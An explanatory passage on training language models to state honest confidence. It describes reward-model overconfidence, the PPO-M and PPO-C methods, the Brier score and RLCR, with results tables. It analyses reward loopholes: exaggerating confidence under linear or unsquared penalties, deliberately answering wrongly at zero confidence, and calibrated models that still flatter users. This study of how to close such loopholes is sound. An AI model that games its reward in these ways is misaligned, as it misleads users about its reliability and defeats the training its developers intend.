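### Teaching reward models about stated confidence

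Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tried to correct this overconfidence within RLHF. They added confidence ratings from 0 to 10 to answers from a standard test of reward models. The reward models consistently gave the same answer a higher score when its confidence rating was high than when it was low, even if it was the worse answer in its original pair.

Leng and colleagues proposed two remedies. For the first, PPO-M, they made two copies of each answer in a preference dataset, one with high confidence and one with low, then trained the reward model further. It learned to prefer high confidence on answers that had won their comparisons and low confidence on answers that had lost.

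The other remedy, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores. The reward model scores an answer with the confidence rating removed, and this formula then adjusts the score:

reward = score + 2 × (score − recent average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Confidence ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose the recent average score is 1. An answer that scores 2 then receives a reward of 2.8 if the model states a confidence of 0.9, and 1.2 if it states 0.1. An answer that scores 0 receives −0.8 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.8 at 0.1. The model therefore gets more reward by stating high confidence in answers that score above the average and low confidence in answers that score below it.

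The table gives results for Llama 3 8B. Calibration error and accuracy are averages calculated from the paper's results on six sets of questions that the model answered without reasoning first. MT-Bench and Arena-Hard measure the general quality of answers.

| Training | Calibration error | Accuracy | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 0.43 | 51% | 7.34 | 10.0 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 0.41 | 54% | 8.00 | 14.6 |
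| PPO-M | 0.37 | 54% | 8.05 | 14.1 |
| PPO-C | 0.33 | 54% | 7.87 | 13.7 |

Both methods improved calibration with little loss of quality. For Mistral 7B, the same averages fell from 0.40 with ordinary RLHF to 0.33 with PPO-M and 0.35 with PPO-C. But the remaining errors are large. On school maths problems, Llama trained with PPO-C was right about 10 percent of the time but stated an average confidence of about 90 percent.

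Neither method requires the correct answer. This makes them easy to use but also limits them, because both treat an answer that raters like, or that a reward model predicts they will like, as correct. If a rater chose the invented birthday of 3 July, PPO-M would train the reward model to favor high confidence in that date.

Another weakness of PPO-C is that its reward changes linearly with stated confidence. Stating 100 percent maximizes the reward when an answer's expected score is above average, and stating 0 percent maximizes it when the expected score is below average, so the reward never favors an intermediate value such as 70 percent.

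### Why the Brier score rewards honest odds

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, does give a model a reason to say 70 percent. It is a penalty equal to the squared difference between stated confidence and the result:

penalty = (q − a)²

Here q is the stated confidence, and a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a model's answer has a 70 percent chance of being right. If the model states 70 percent, the penalty is 0.09 when it is right and 0.49 when it is wrong, so the expected penalty is:

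0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

With a stated confidence of 100 percent, the penalty is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the expected penalty is 0.30. The next table compares the Brier score with a penalty that uses the unsquared difference.

| Stated confidence | Expected Brier penalty | Expected penalty without squaring |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
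| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If the penalty is the unsquared gap between the model's stated confidence q and the outcome, the model does best by exaggerating. The Brier score squares that gap, so when the true chance is p, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is 0 only when q equals p. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, also called a proper loss.

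The Brier score alone has an obvious loophole. A model could give an answer it knows to be wrong, state 0 percent confidence and pay no penalty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by also rewarding correct answers. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses:

reward = a − (q − a)²

If a model states 70 percent confidence in an answer that has a 70 percent chance of being right, its expected reward is now 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49. In general, if the answer has a probability p of being right and the model states p, the expected reward is p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right.

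With some other proper scoring rules, a model would sometimes earn more by being wrong on purpose. Under the logarithmic penalty used in pretraining, an answer with a 50 percent chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0 percent confidence would earn 0. The Brier penalty avoids this because it never exceeds 1.

### What training on the Brier score achieved

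Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA that require combining facts from different passages. They removed one or both of the relevant passages from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information it needed. They compared RLCR with training that rewarded only correctness, and tested each model on other HotpotQA questions and six other datasets.

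| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA while accuracy stayed about the same. It also scored 0.69 at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones, compared with 0.50, which is chance, for the model trained only for correctness. Calibration error doesn't measure this ability, since a model could achieve a low error by stating 62 percent confidence every time, which wouldn't help users judge individual answers.

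The new reward accounted for most of the improvement in calibration. Damani and colleagues found that instructing the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty, without the new reward, lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. On the other question sets, RLCR still had an error of 0.21, so calibration learned on one kind of question carried over only partly. A separate model trained to judge the answers did nearly as well on those sets, with an error of 0.24, but running two models takes more computation.

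Later work extends the method. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains models to consider several possible answers instead of just one.

Damani and colleagues did not ask people whether they liked the calibrated answers. The studies of human advisers give some reason for optimism, because people accepted numerical probabilities more readily than "I'm not sure". But if raters still preferred answers that sounded certain, a developer who later trained the model on their ratings could undo some of the improvement in calibration.

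RLCR could also help a chatbot decline questions when it does not know the answer. The method still trains the model to answer every question, but a developer could have the chatbot decline whenever its confidence falls below a chosen level, which could be set higher for medical doses than for film trivia.

### Questions without a known answer

To use RLCR, a developer needs to know which answers are right. In the HotpotQA experiment, a program compared each answer with the correct text. For other questions, such as whether it rained or whether a computer program ran, the developer could wait for the result. But no result settles whether a user was wrong to lie to a friend, so the developer has nothing to compare a stated confidence of 70 percent with.

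Personal advice can have observable consequences even when there is no single right answer. A friend might accept an apology or end the friendship, but a developer would still have to decide which outcome was better, and for whom. A rater who sees the outcome might notice that flattering advice made a quarrel worse. The Brier score does not measure that failure, so a model with perfectly calibrated answers to factual questions could still flatter its users.

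Delayed feedback is even harder to use for harmful requests, because a successful refusal may prevent the event that would have shown it was right. If a chatbot refuses to help track a former partner's phone and nothing happens, nobody can tell from that one case whether the refusal prevented harm. A simulation could supply the missing outcome, but its developer would first have to decide whose losses to include.
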